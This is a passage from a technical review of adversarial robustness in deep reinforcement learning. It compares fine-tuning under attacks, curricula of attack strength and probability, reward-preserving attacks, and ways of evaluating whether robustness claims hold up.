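Ayabe and colleagues first trained each agent for 5 million steps only on a fixed dataset of expert behaviour. They used TD3+BC, a variant of DDPG that also penalises actions unlike those in the data. They then removed that penalty and trained the agent in the simulator for 1 million steps, with an attack probability p of 0.5 on Hopper and 0.1 on the other two robots. They searched for damaging values of δ with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones.

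The table gives the score with working motors, then the score under the adversarial faults. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert, and every score is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Pretrained only | From scratch, with attacks | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 / 13.7 | 80.9 / 57.0 | 88.5 / 16.7 | 102.5 / 57.4 | 84.3 / 83.5 |
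| HalfCheetah | 96.6 / 12.1 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 89.7 / 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 / −21.0 | 34.4 / 24.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 | 134.2 / 56.2 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Adversarial fine-tuning gave the highest score under attack on every task. On Ant, it reached 91.6, compared with 24.0 for training from scratch. It also scored much higher than fine-tuning without faults, so the extra training alone does not explain the gain.

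The comparison with training from scratch is much less informative, because the training budgets were not equal. The fine-tuned agents trained for 5 million steps on expert data before their 1 million steps in the simulator. Ayabe and colleagues count only the simulator steps when they call the method sample-efficient, and they don't state how long they trained the agents that had no pretraining.

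The agents trained under attack from the start also did poorly in normal conditions, scoring only about 34 on HalfCheetah and Ant. Under attack, they lost 19% of their score on HalfCheetah, while the fine-tuned agents lost 38%. On Ant, both lost about 30%. The fine-tuned agents kept a clearly larger share of their score only on Hopper. On HalfCheetah and Ant, even agents fine-tuned without any faults beat those trained under attack from the start. The pretrained agents' advantage on these two tasks therefore comes mostly from being better at walking.

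Fine-tuned agents typically got worse at first and then recovered quickly. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the recovery to the perturbations, which push the agent to try unfamiliar actions. The initial drop may have little to do with the adversary, since agents often get worse for a while when they move from a fixed dataset to live interaction. Hopper's final scores fit this explanation, since its natural score fell from 111.1 to 84.3 after fine-tuning with attacks and to 88.5 after fine-tuning without them.

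The robustness was partly specific to the attack. In a further experiment, Ayabe and colleagues used PGD to compute a new motor fault at every step. Fine-tuning the Ant agent against constant faults for 3 million steps raised its score under constant faults from −21.0 to 118.5, but lowered its score under these changing faults from 72.1 to 49.6. An agent fine-tuned against the changing faults scored 97.1 under them. In all these tests, the attacks targeted the pretrained agent, not the agent being tested, so an attack tailored to the tested agent might do more damage.

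Pretraining with implicit Q-learning, another method for fixed datasets, gave similar results. After 3 million steps of fine-tuning with SAC, scores under attack rose from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant. Hopper's natural score dropped from 107.6 to 73.6, while the other two natural scores improved.

Ayabe and colleagues also tested how much of the clean training to carry over. Putting some of the expert data into the replay buffer at the start of fine-tuning helped HalfCheetah and Ant, though going beyond 10% added little. On Hopper, using less of the expert data worked better. Keeping the penalty for departing from the expert's actions slowed learning on all three robots and slightly lowered their final scores.

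### Scheduling the attack probability

In the same study, Ayabe and colleagues compared three schedules for p. One kept it fixed, one raised it by a constant amount at each update, and one adjusted it according to the agent's performance:

p ← clip to between 0 and 1 [ p + η · (R̄(n) − R̄(n−1)) ],

where R̄(n) = 0.9 · R(n) + 0.1 · R̄(n−1) is a smoothed version of R(n), the agent's latest test score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and η is 0.7, an improvement from 0.60 to 0.70 in the smoothed score raises p by 0.07. A decline of the same size lowers it by 0.07.

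As long as p stays between 0 and 1, these changes add up to η times the total improvement since fine-tuning began, so the attack probability stops rising when the agent stops improving. The test episodes include attacks at the current p, so raising p tends to lower the next score, which then lowers p.

The linear schedule keeps raising p regardless. To make the comparison fair, Ayabe and colleagues set the linear schedule's maximum p so that both changing schedules had the same average p over 3 million steps. Each cell again gives the natural score, then the score under attack.

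| Task | Fixed, 1 million steps | Linear, 1 million | Linear, 3 million | Performance-based, 1 million | Performance-based, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 84.3 / 83.5 | 95.1 / 30.7 | 76.5 / 79.1 | 100.2 / 87.9 | 97.5 / 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 89.7 / 55.3 | 91.7 / 58.7 | 88.7 / 76.4 | 89.0 / 63.4 | 93.0 / 75.1 |
| Ant | 130.0 / 91.6 | 125.0 / 84.6 | 123.7 / 117.7 | 124.8 / 98.2 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

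After 3 million steps, the two changing schedules gave about the same robustness, but the performance-based one gave better natural scores. Forgetting was clearest on Hopper, where the linear schedule's natural score fell from 95.1 to 76.5 as p rose, compared with drops of only 3.0 and 1.3 points on the other two robots. Ayabe and colleagues explain that perturbed experience gradually comes to dominate the replay buffer, so the agent practices ordinary walking less.

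The performance-based schedule did not fully prevent forgetting. On Hopper, its natural score fell from 100.2 to 75.0 after 2 million steps, then recovered to 97.5. The linear schedule was ahead at 2 million steps, with 86.8, so the ranking depends on when training stops. The fixed schedule ran for only 1 million steps, so the table doesn't show whether it would have caught up with the others.

A short proof supports raising p only as fast as the agent improves. If raising p from 0 to 1 can lower the return by at most L, and an update raises the expected return at the current p by ΔJ, then the expected return does not fall as long as p rises by at most ΔJ/L. With L = 50 and a gain of 1 point, p can rise by 0.02 without lowering the expected return.

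The proof assumes that learning at a fixed p never lowers the expected return, which is false when training is unstable. It also concerns the return at the current attack probability, not the natural return, so an agent could meet the condition at every update and still lose the ability to walk with working motors.

### When a finished agent earns nothing

Late fine-tuning may also fail to get started. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, point out that an attack that disables an agent completely leaves it no rewards to learn from. They studied Overcooked, a cooking game in which the adversary places up to three extra items, such as onions or dishes, before play begins. The items are really there, so this is again not an observation attack. In some kitchens, the attack cut agents' scores from hundreds of points to nearly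 zero.

Wang and Liu's remedy, boosted adversarial training (BAT), adds an imitation stage before fine-tuning. The agent learns to copy its own earlier behaviour in the original kitchen and to behave similarly when extra items appear. For the altered kitchens, they soften the action probabilities it copies by dividing the network's raw score for each action by 1.5 before the softmax. If two actions have scores of 2 and 0, softening changes their probabilities from 88% and 12% to 79% and 21%. This gives the agent a rough policy that it can still adapt to the new items. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning then runs for 8 million steps, compared with 10 million in the original training.

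The table gives each agent's average score over the six kitchens. The second agent trained on altered kitchens without first becoming competent in the original one.

| Training | Original kitchen | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice in the original kitchen | 374 | 18 |
| Altered kitchens during ordinary training | 368 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 164 |

BAT's lead under attack comes almost entirely from two kitchens. In the other four, early exposure did about as well or slightly better. Wang and Liu did not report results for late fine-tuning without the imitation stage, so their experiments don't show that it would have failed. Wang and Liu also don't say whether the agents with early exposure trained for as many total steps as BAT's agents.

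When the adversary falsifies observations, a robust regulariser can replace the imitation stage, because the agent keeps earning rewards while the penalty takes effect. Once the agent has some resistance, a trainer could begin attacking its actual observations.

### Early or late exposure

The argument for early exposure is that a network trained on clean observations may learn to depend on fine details that an adversary can easily alter. Fine-tuning then has to undo a dependence that early exposure could have prevented. Kos and Song's fragmented map of actions is consistent with this argument, but they had no agent with early exposure for comparison.

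Exploration is another reason to start early. An agent that has always walked home past the bomb may never try the longer route during fine-tuning, because its few random actions rarely add up to a whole detour. An agent attacked while it is still exploring can compare both routes before settling on one. The early attacks don't have to be strong. For the SAC agents on Ant, the adversary began with almost pure noise.

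If the adversary is switched on late, the agent is already competent and earns rewards it can learn from. The adversary can also use the agent's value estimates to identify more accurately which mistakes lose a lot of reward. One clean agent can serve as the starting point for many defences, and the trainer knows exactly how well it performed before the attacks began.

The evidence supports some clean or nearly clean training before full-strength attacks, but it does not show that the agent must be fully trained first. In ProcGen, a warm-up lasting a tenth of the run worked about as well as a complete one, at least for a method that never falsifies the observations the agent acts on. Pretrained agents had a large advantage in Ayabe and colleagues' study, but they faced a different threat and had far more training, so the result can't show whether observation attacks require full pretraining.

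### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would give every agent the same total number of training steps, including any pretraining, and the same access to expert data. It would also include an agent trained without attacks throughout, to show what ordinary training alone achieves.

Agents that train for the same number of steps can meet different numbers of perturbed observations, depending on when the adversary is switched on. Raising the attack probability for agents that start later can equalize their exposure. Over 10 million steps, an agent meets 4 million perturbed observations if 40% are perturbed throughout, if half are perturbed after a 2-million-step warm-up, or if all are perturbed in the last 4 million steps. However, the attack probability can by itself determine whether an agent recovers, so a second set of runs would have to keep it the same and let total exposure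 vary.

If the perturbation budget ε rises from zero, the agent effectively gets a warm-up even when attacks begin at the first step. Experiments should therefore test attacks from the first step in two versions, one with a rising budget and one at full strength.

Agents that meet the adversary at different points in training also differ in other ways, which could be mistaken for an effect of timing. For example, an agent that has already finished training often has a low exploration rate and a replay buffer full of clean experience. The trainer should either carry both over in every case or reset both in every case. At the end, the trainer should test each agent against new attacks designed for it, using enough training runs per timing to estimate how often that timing fails.

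## Raising the attack strength in stages

Even a fully trained agent may learn nothing from an adversary that is too strong. The penalty-based methods raise the perturbation budget ε smoothly within a single run, and on Atari they usually stop at 1/255. Wu and Vorobeychik wanted agents that could withstand budgets up to 25 times larger. They divided training into stages, raised the budget slightly at each stage, and tested the agent before starting the next.

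### Why a large budget can be out of reach

When a network's output is roughly linear in its inputs, the largest possible shift in a Q-value grows roughly in proportion to the attack budget. In the earlier example with 28,224 inputs and weights of 0.01, a budget of 1/255 could shift a Q-value by about 1.1, and a budget of 25/255 could shift it by about 28. A wrong move in Pong rarely loses more than a point or two, so at the larger budget the output at the worst observation has almost nothing to do with the game. Training on such large errors can push the network towards ignoring its input, which removes the errors but leaves the agent unable to play.

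When the budget rises from 10/255 to 11/255, the possible shift in the linear case grows by only a tenth. An agent whose network already withstands 10/255 still acts correctly at most falsified observations, and training has only a few mistakes to correct.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, describe a similar difficulty with adversaries that push a simulated robot off course. If the adversary always chooses its best action, the joint training problem is very hard to solve. A random adversary leaves an ordinary learning problem, but the agent gains little robustness. Their method, QARL, starts with a random adversary and makes it more rational as the agent improves, by lowering a temperature much like the one in VALT-SOFT. QARL outperformed training against a fully rational adversary on a range of simulated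 robots. It changes how well the adversary chooses, while BARPO changes the adversary's goal and Wu and Vorobeychik change how large an alteration it may make.

### The bootstrapped curriculum

Their method is called bootstrapped opportunistic adversarial curriculum learning (BCL). It works as follows:

1. List the budgets in steps of 1/255 up to the target, and start with an agent that already withstands a small one.
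2. Train a copy of the current best agent at the next budget for 4.5 million frames, raising ε gradually from the old level to the new one.
3. Test the copy with and without attacks. Repeat from the same starting agent up to K times, or stop early once a copy passes a set threshold.
4. Keep the copy with the best score and discard the others.
5. Test the kept agent at larger budgets. Move to the next level, or skip ahead, at most to the smallest budget that the agent cannot yet handle.
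6. Return to step 2 until the agent withstands the target.

The falsified observations enter through the loss, which has the same form as RADIAL's: κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times an adversarial loss. If δ is the perturbation and a the action taken, the adversarial loss is

[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s + δ, a) ]² + Σ over y ≠ a of [ Q(s, y) − Q(s + δ, y) ]².

The first term trains the value of the chosen action at the falsified observation towards the ordinary target. The sum keeps the values of the other actions close to their values at the true observation. Suppose the target is 5 and the network outputs 3 for the chosen action at the falsified observation, while the value of the only other action moves from 2 to 2.5. The loss is then (5 − 3)² + (2.5 − 2)² = 4.25.

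Different settings of the same algorithm give four training methods:

- One-stage training goes straight to a single budget, with one run.
- The plain schedule goes through every level in turn, with one run at each.
- The conservative curriculum goes through every level and always trains all K copies.
- The skipping curriculum stops as soon as a copy passes and jumps over levels the agent has already mastered.

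### Results on three Atari games

The Pong table gives the lowest score under four attacks. Each row shows the middle one of three independent repeats of the whole procedure.

| Method | No attack | 10/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 | Training runs per repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 20.8 | 9.9 | −20.8 | −21.0 | 1 |
| Plain schedule | 21.0 | 20.4 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 25 |
| Conservative curriculum | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 66 |
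| Skipping curriculum | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 18–20 |

The one-stage agent in the table trained at an attack budget of 25/255. It still played almost perfectly without an attack, but lost every point when attacked at that budget. Agents trained directly at 10/255 also did badly, scoring −21.0, −16.7 and −17.7 when tested at 10/255.

The plain schedule was unreliable. Its three repeats scored −21.0, 20.4 and 21.0 at 10/255. These scores are for the best agent found during each repeat, because the final agents played extremely badly. By contrast, none of the six repeats of the two bootstrapped curricula scored below 20.1 at any budget in the table.

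Agents lost robustness sooner in the other two games. For these, Wu and Vorobeychik also tried a combined method that first runs the curriculum with RADIAL's interval bounds, then switches to specific perturbations when the bounds stop working.

| Game | Method | No attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | One-stage | 1,271 | 129 | 6 | 0 |
| BankHeist | Plain schedule | 1,311 | 245 | 1 | 0 |
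| BankHeist | Conservative | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 |
| BankHeist | Skipping | 1,308 | 1,096 | 664 | 587 |
| BankHeist | Combined | 1,215 | 1,093 | 1,011 | 962 |
| RoadRunner | One-stage | 39,890 | 20,160 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | Plain schedule | 47,925 | 37,745 | 10 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | Conservative | 45,815 | 31,305 | 11,405 | 6,335 |
| RoadRunner | Skipping | 44,275 | 40,060 | 15,785 | 1,195 |
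| RoadRunner | Combined | 42,490 | 42,490 | 37,665 | 25,325 |

On RoadRunner at 5/255, the plain schedule beat the conservative curriculum but not the skipping or combined methods, and at larger budgets it scored almost nothing. The combined method did best at 15/255 in both games, and switching to perturbations took few further runs. Six on BankHeist raised the score at 15/255 from 229 to 962, and three on RoadRunner raised it from 6,350 to 25,325. But each of these results comes from a single repeat. On Pong the switch was impossible because the bound-trained agent's gradients had almost vanished.

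### Separating the schedule from the selection

BCL both raises the attack budget in stages and chooses among several runs, and the tables do not show how much each contributes. Neither one-stage training nor the plain schedule chooses among runs, and both start from ordinary DQN agents, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the schedule. However, the one-stage agents trained for 4.5 million frames, while the full plain schedule on Pong took 112.5 million. Training a one-stage agent for equally long would show whether the small steps matter or only the extra training does.

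Besides selection, the conservative curriculum also differs from the plain schedule because it started from RADIAL agents that already withstood attacks of strength 3/255. On Pong and BankHeist, it also used a different κ.

The versions that use interval bounds are a much cleaner test of selection. They all start from RADIAL agents and use the same settings, but some train once per stage, while others retrain up to three times if the natural return falls below a threshold. The scores below are for all three repeats at 10/255.

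| Game | One run per stage | Up to three runs per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0, −20.6, −21.0 | −21.0, 21.0, 21.0 |
| Freeway | 11.9, 33.1, 9.7 | 32.2, 33.4, 32.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,243, 60, 199 | 1,224, 1,201, 1,161 |
| RoadRunner | 37,865, 45,320, 17,050 | 37,865, 45,320, 37,995 |

The first two RoadRunner repeats are the same in both columns because no stage needed a second attempt. Selection mainly made good results more common, since the best repeat without it did about as well as the best with it. Training stopped after two bad stages in a row, so the two failed Pong repeats in the middle column ended after four stages, while the successful one lasted ten.

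In a long chain of stages, even occasional failures make the whole chain likely to fail. If each run succeeds four times in five, a chain of 22 stages with one run per stage succeeds less than 1% of the time. With three runs at each stage, the chance rises to 84%. Training three complete chains and keeping the best one takes the same number of runs but succeeds only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that runs are independent and that testing reliably identifies a good agent.

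In tests with PPO, Wu and Vorobeychik found training stable enough that they didn't need selection. The table shows scores on Jumper, a platform game with randomly generated levels, under a 30-step PGD attack. Each row for trained agents gives the average score of three agents, tested on the easy levels used in training.

| Training | No attack | 10/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 8.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
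| One-stage at 10/255 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| One-stage at 20/255 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| One-stage at 40/255 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Staged, with skipping | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

The staged agents needed only four runs each and did best at every budget. Since their training involved no selection, the schedule or the longer training must account for the gain. Stages were not necessary on FruitBot, though, where one-stage training at 20/255 scored 24.4 at that budget, staged training scored 24.2, and ordinary PPO scored −0.7.

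### The cost of repeated runs

Each Atari run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. One repeat on Pong therefore took 12 hours for one-stage training, 300 for the plain schedule and 792, or 33 days, for the conservative curriculum. The conservative curriculum discarded the agents from two thirds of its runs.

The skipping curriculum needed at most 240 hours on Pong. It did far better than the plain schedule with fewer runs, so extra computation alone cannot explain its advantage. In the other games, it reduced the average number of runs from 51 to 24 on Freeway, from 60 to 42 on BankHeist and from 36 to 20 on RoadRunner. Part of the saving comes from stopping once a copy passes the threshold, since the agents usually skipped only one or two levels at a time.

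Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that skipping may also improve robustness by preventing the agent from overfitting to small perturbations, but the evidence is mixed. On RoadRunner at 15/255, all three skipping agents scored lower than all three conservative ones.

### Keeping the stages stable

The score that decides which copy to keep is

natural return + ½ · (return at the current budget + return at the previous budget).

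Suppose one Pong agent scores 21 without an attack and 14 and 10 at the two budgets, for a total of 33 (21 plus the average of 14 and 10). Another scores 16 in all three tests, for a total of 32. The rule keeps the first agent, even though it loses more points under attack, because agents with a high natural return tended to stay more stable in later stages.

The weight κ usually falls from 1 to 0.5 during each run, so training begins with the ordinary loss alone and ends with equal weight on both losses. For runs that started from RADIAL agents on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, Wu and Vorobeychik kept κ at 0.8, the same value as in RADIAL, because this made the transition smoother. The falling weight therefore cannot have made their Pong agents robust.

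When the combined method switched to perturbations on RoadRunner, the usual learning rate of 0.000125 caused a large drop in natural return. Wu and Vorobeychik cut the rate a thousandfold, and the agent then kept its skill while becoming more robust.

The small replay buffer matters more in a staged curriculum because it also discards perturbations made with a smaller budget. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) similarly warn in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* that a very large buffer can mix experience from different stages.

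Their own curriculum trains a drone to avoid moving obstacles and tries to limit forgetting directly. At each stage, they freeze the critic from the previous stage and train the new one to produce a similar distribution of temporal-difference errors under stronger attacks. To compare two batches of errors, they sort both and average the absolute differences between values in the same position. For example, the distance between errors of 1, 2 and 4 and errors of 2, 2 and 5 is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The curriculum ends when the distance between successive stages is small enough.

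When an attacker falsified the drone's satellite position by a fixed amount, an attack not used in training, the drone completed 99–100% of its missions. The best of the other robust methods completed 20–24%, but these are weak baselines, since an ordinary agent with no defence also did better than they did. The measure of forgetting also has a weakness. Sorting the errors discards which state each one belongs to, so a critic's errors could shift to entirely different states without any penalty.

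### Attacks that preserve part of the return

A staged budget is the same in every state, but some states leave much less room for error. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover in open country from an attack that hides nearly everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. Strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take another route if one exists, but if it has to cross, the attacks there must be weak enough for it to succeed.

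The paper therefore limits the damage an attack may do and lets the size of the perturbation vary. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ].

Each Q is the return of the best policy under one of three conditions: this attack, the strongest allowed attack, or no attack. If the clean value is 100 and the worst-case value is 20, α = 0.6 means an agent adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. With α = 0, any allowed attack is acceptable, and with α = 1, the attack may not reduce the achievable return.

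α also affects which route the agent learns to prefer. Suppose a bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, while a detour is worth 90 and 40. If the attack achieves the worst case on both routes, α = 0.6 gives 68 for the bridge and 70 for the detour, so the agent should take the detour. With α = 0.8, the bridge is better, at 84 to 80. If the strongest attack wiped out all reward on both routes, the bridge would be better at any α above zero. The set of allowed attacks must therefore be small enough for safer routes to keep some advantage in the worst case.

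The exact definition requires optimal policies, which are unknown, so the practical version uses a slowly updated copy of the agent. A critic estimates the return this copy would earn under different attack sizes in the current state. The algorithm tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one that keeps the estimate above the minimum return. It then draws the attack size at random, with a 99% chance that it falls below this largest size. Most attacks are much smaller, and the average is about 0.065 when the largest size is 0.3. As the agent improves, it can tolerate larger attacks, so the difficulty can rise without a fixed list of stages.

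The experiments used HalfCheetah and a SAC agent trained for 20 million clean steps, then fine-tuned under observation attacks for another 30 million, with three training runs per setting. Attack size here is the length of the whole perturbation vector, so the values are not comparable with the ℓ∞ budgets above. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well over a wide range of attack sizes, and α = 0.6 worked best.

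Agents fine-tuned with a constant attack size were robust mainly at that size, and did much less well against clearly weaker or stronger attacks. The one-stage Jumper agents show a similar pattern, since those trained at 10/255 did best of the three groups at 10/255 and worst at 40/255. Drawing the size uniformly at random made agents robust to a broader range of sizes, but less robust than training with α = 0.6, which also kept a higher natural return. According to the paper's appendix, agents trained for a particular attack size sometimes did slightly better at that size than the α = 0.6 agents.

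The comparison does not show that adapting the attack to each state caused the improvement, because the two methods also used different mixes of attack sizes. The reward-preserving method used many small attacks and occasional ones of up to 0.5, unlike the uniform baseline. A baseline that drew sizes from a similar mix regardless of state would separate the two effects.

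## Testing whether the robustness is real

Although an attack can prove that an agent is fragile, a score that holds up doesn't prove that the agent is robust, because the attack may have missed the observations that would have lowered it. Oikarinen and colleagues tested SA-DQN and RADIAL agents with ten-step PGD at 5/255, five times the budget used in training. Wu and Vorobeychik later tested the released agents at the same budget with 30-step PGD and with attacks that start from random points in the box. The last column gives the lowest score they found, except for Pong, where it gives the score under PGD alone.

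| Game | Agent | Ten-step PGD | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | −17.7 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,183 | 582 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,130 | 1,126 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 23,820 | 7,195 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 3,350 | 985 |

On BankHeist the stronger test reversed the ranking. RADIAL had been slightly ahead of SA-DQN and ended up with about half its score.

### When the gradient misleads the attack

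More PGD steps do not always make an attack stronger. When Wu and Vorobeychik trained Pong agents in stages with interval bounds, they found that the agents' gradients were nearly zero almost everywhere. The table compares two of these agents with two that were trained in one stage on specific perturbations. "Many starts" tries up to 1,000 random starting points per frame and keeps the first that changes the agent's action. "Lowest value" tries 1,000 and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value.

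| Agent | Budget | 30-step PGD | One random start | Many starts | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, interval bounds, repeat 2 | 20/255 | 21.0 | 12.3 | −20.9 | −20.7 |
| Pong, interval bounds, repeat 2 | 25/255 | 21.0 | −20.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, interval bounds, repeat 3 | 25/255 | 21.0 | 20.6 | −16.6 | −6.5 |
| Pong, one-stage at 10/255, repeat 2 | 10/255 | −16.7 | 20.1 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
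| BankHeist, one-stage at 15/255, repeat 3 | 15/255 | 0 | 674 | 554 | 648 |

With PGD as the only test, both interval-bound agents would have had perfect scores at 25/255, level with the best agents in the study.

If the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. The output can be flat around the true observation and still change sharply elsewhere in the box, which the gradient does not show. A random start begins the search at a different point. If the gradient is zero there too, the attack amounts to random noise. At 25/255, a single random start per frame made one of these agents lose nearly every point.

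The bottom two rows show the opposite. These agents have useful gradients, so 30 steps of PGD find damaging observations that the random starts miss. Using only random starts would have greatly overestimated both agents' robustness. As the third row shows, even picking the lowest Q-value can backfire, because it relies on the agent's own estimates of how bad each action is.

Some failed attacks can be caught by checking whether the agent's lowest score rises with the perturbation budget. The true worst-case return can't rise, because every perturbation allowed at 15/255 is also allowed at 20/255. In Freeway, one agent trained with interval bounds had lowest scores of 11.9 at 10/255, 0.2 at 15/255 and 13.0 at 20/255. Its worst-case score at 20/255 is therefore at most about 0.2, so the attacks at that budget missed more damaging perturbations. The attacks on the agent in the study's main table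 have the same problem, since its scores rise from 9.7 to 11.6 to 18.0.

Misleading gradients also affect training. In FruitBot, the single-step attack used for training sometimes stopped finding harmful perturbations while 30-step PGD still found them. Wu and Vorobeychik ended training at that point because further training on useless perturbations made the agent less robust.

### Fitting the attack to the finished agent

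A sound test also needs an adversary that learns to lower the agent's long-run return, and one kind may not be enough. On the Ant task, agents that withstood the SA-RL attack failed under PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues.

Learned adversaries can fail to learn, so the tester has to tune them. Zhang and colleagues searched over the learning rates of the adversary's two networks, its exploration bonus and its clipping constant. They also trained 30 value functions per agent for the robust Sarsa attack and reported the strongest result. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* shows that this search has to be repeated for every agent, because the settings that produced the strongest adversary against one training method were often ineffective against another. A benchmark that tunes the adversary on ordinary PPO and then fixes its settings will therefore tend to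 overstate the robustness of new defences.

The effort spent searching for attackers should also be equal across methods. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* used about seventy training runs to find the strongest attacker for an agent, and the same number for every method it compared. Equal numbers matter because the lowest of many noisy averages is partly due to chance. Suppose 2,000 equally strong adversaries each play 20 episodes, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000. The lowest average will be about 770 below the true one by chance. Replaying the strongest adversary on fresh episodes removes this error.

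An agent's training adversary is a poor test of its robustness compared with a new one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trained agents against a single learned adversary and swapped adversaries between training runs. Each agent did well against its own adversary and very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries at once withstood the swaps. Swapping adversaries takes almost no extra work if several runs already exist, but a new adversary trained against the final agent is a harder test.

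The test should cover attack budgets below and above the one used in training, since agents can specialise in a single budget. It should also include, as a baseline, an agent that ignores its observations. Wu and Vorobeychik dropped CoinRun, a platform game that Oikarinen and colleagues had used, because repeating one fixed action scored about as well as RADIAL-PPO at any budget. High robust return in such a game doesn't show that the agent can act on falsified observations.

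### What certificates add

An agent's return under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case return, and a certificate can provide a lower bound. Convex relaxation computes this lower bound without searching along gradients, so flat gradients don't invalidate it.

An agent's score under attack can be far higher than the score calculated from its bounds. In the original tests on RoadRunner, SA-DQN trained with relaxation scored nearly 45,000 under PGD, whether the attack took ten steps or 50. But when Oikarinen and colleagues tested an SA-DQN agent by making it take the worst actions that its bounds could not rule out, it scored 0. Some of those actions may be impossible to trigger, so the true worst-case score lies somewhere between the two. The similar scores at ten and 50 steps therefore don't show that PGD found the worst case.

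Certificates are most useful for small budgets and simple games, such as Pong at 1/255, where they can cover every action in a game. As the budget grows, interval bounds become too loose to be useful. A certificate also applies only to the budget and states it was computed for. It shows only that an action will not change, so an agent that always moves left would pass perfectly, however badly it played.

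The theoretical bound behind SA-PPO offers little help. Andam and colleagues found an error in its constant, which should be 20,000 times the largest reward when γ = 0.99, not 19,802 times. They also replaced the worst state in the bound with an average over the states the agent visits, but the bound is still uninformative unless the average change in behaviour is tiny.

### Which agent gets reported

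All of these tests measure one finished agent, whereas a claim about a method needs several training runs.

Wu and Vorobeychik's main table gives the plain schedule a score of 20.4 ± 0.2 on Pong at 10/255, but one of its three repeats lost every point. The 0.2 is the standard error over 20 episodes played by one agent. The standard deviation is about 0.9 between those episodes and about 24 between the three repeats. Error bars computed from one agent's episodes, whether standard errors or standard deviations, don't include the variation between repeats.

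One-stage training shows how much the choice of summary matters. Wu and Vorobeychik trained nine such agents on Pong, three at each of three budgets, and tested them all at 10/255:

| Summary of the nine agents | Score at 10/255 |
|---|---|
| Best agent | 18.3 |
| Published score: best of the three median agents | 9.9 |
| Mean of all nine | −3.6 |
| Median of all nine | −13.6 |

The published figure favours the baseline, and it is possible to check only because the appendix lists every run.

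Reporting the best run hides how often training fails. If a method collapses in 80% of runs, the best of ten will still be a good agent 89% of the time. The published score would not distinguish this method from one that always works. Using the same test to select the best agent and to score it makes the problem worse, since part of that agent's lead is luck.

The median is a better summary, but it can hide failures in almost half the runs. If a method collapses in 40% of runs, the median agent will still be good in about 65% of experiments with three runs and 83% of experiments with 21, so adding runs makes the median more reliable but also more likely to hide the failures. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* trained eight agents per method and, to save computation, evaluated only the median one. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the other seven would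 have performed against the strongest attackers.

Andam and colleagues' 2,328 learned adversaries give good evidence about the robustness of the agents they reported. But those agents were the most robust ones from a search over settings, so the results are much weaker evidence about how robust an agent from a new training run would be.

A comparison can also omit a method entirely. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* excludes a rival called ACoE (adversarial counterfactual error) because it had not converged after 2 million steps. The paper discloses this, but readers can't tell from its results table whether ACoE fails in every run or only needs more training.

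Once the agents are trained, it takes little extra work to report the natural and robust return of every run and the number of runs that collapsed, with collapse defined by a threshold chosen in advance. Three successes out of three are weak evidence of stability, since a method that fails half the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in eight.

### Changes that no adversary chose

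Agents can pass all these tests and still fail when the image changes in an ordinary way. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared SA-DQN and RADIAL agents with ordinary double DQN agents on Atari games, using image changes that did not depend on the agent. These included increased brightness or contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two and slight changes of perspective. Korkmaz measured damage as the drop in an agent's score divided by the gap between its normal score and the game's minimum score.

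The direct comparison at fixed settings, on BankHeist and Pong, is weak evidence about which training is better. Korkmaz had already shown that these settings ruined the performance of ordinary agents, and nearly all of them did the same to the adversarially trained agents. The clearest difference, under blur, favoured adversarial training. On BankHeist, blur reduced SA-DQN's performance by 0.3%, while RADIAL and the ordinary agent each lost about 98%. On Pong, SA-DQN lost about 80%, RADIAL 90% and the ordinary agent 100%.

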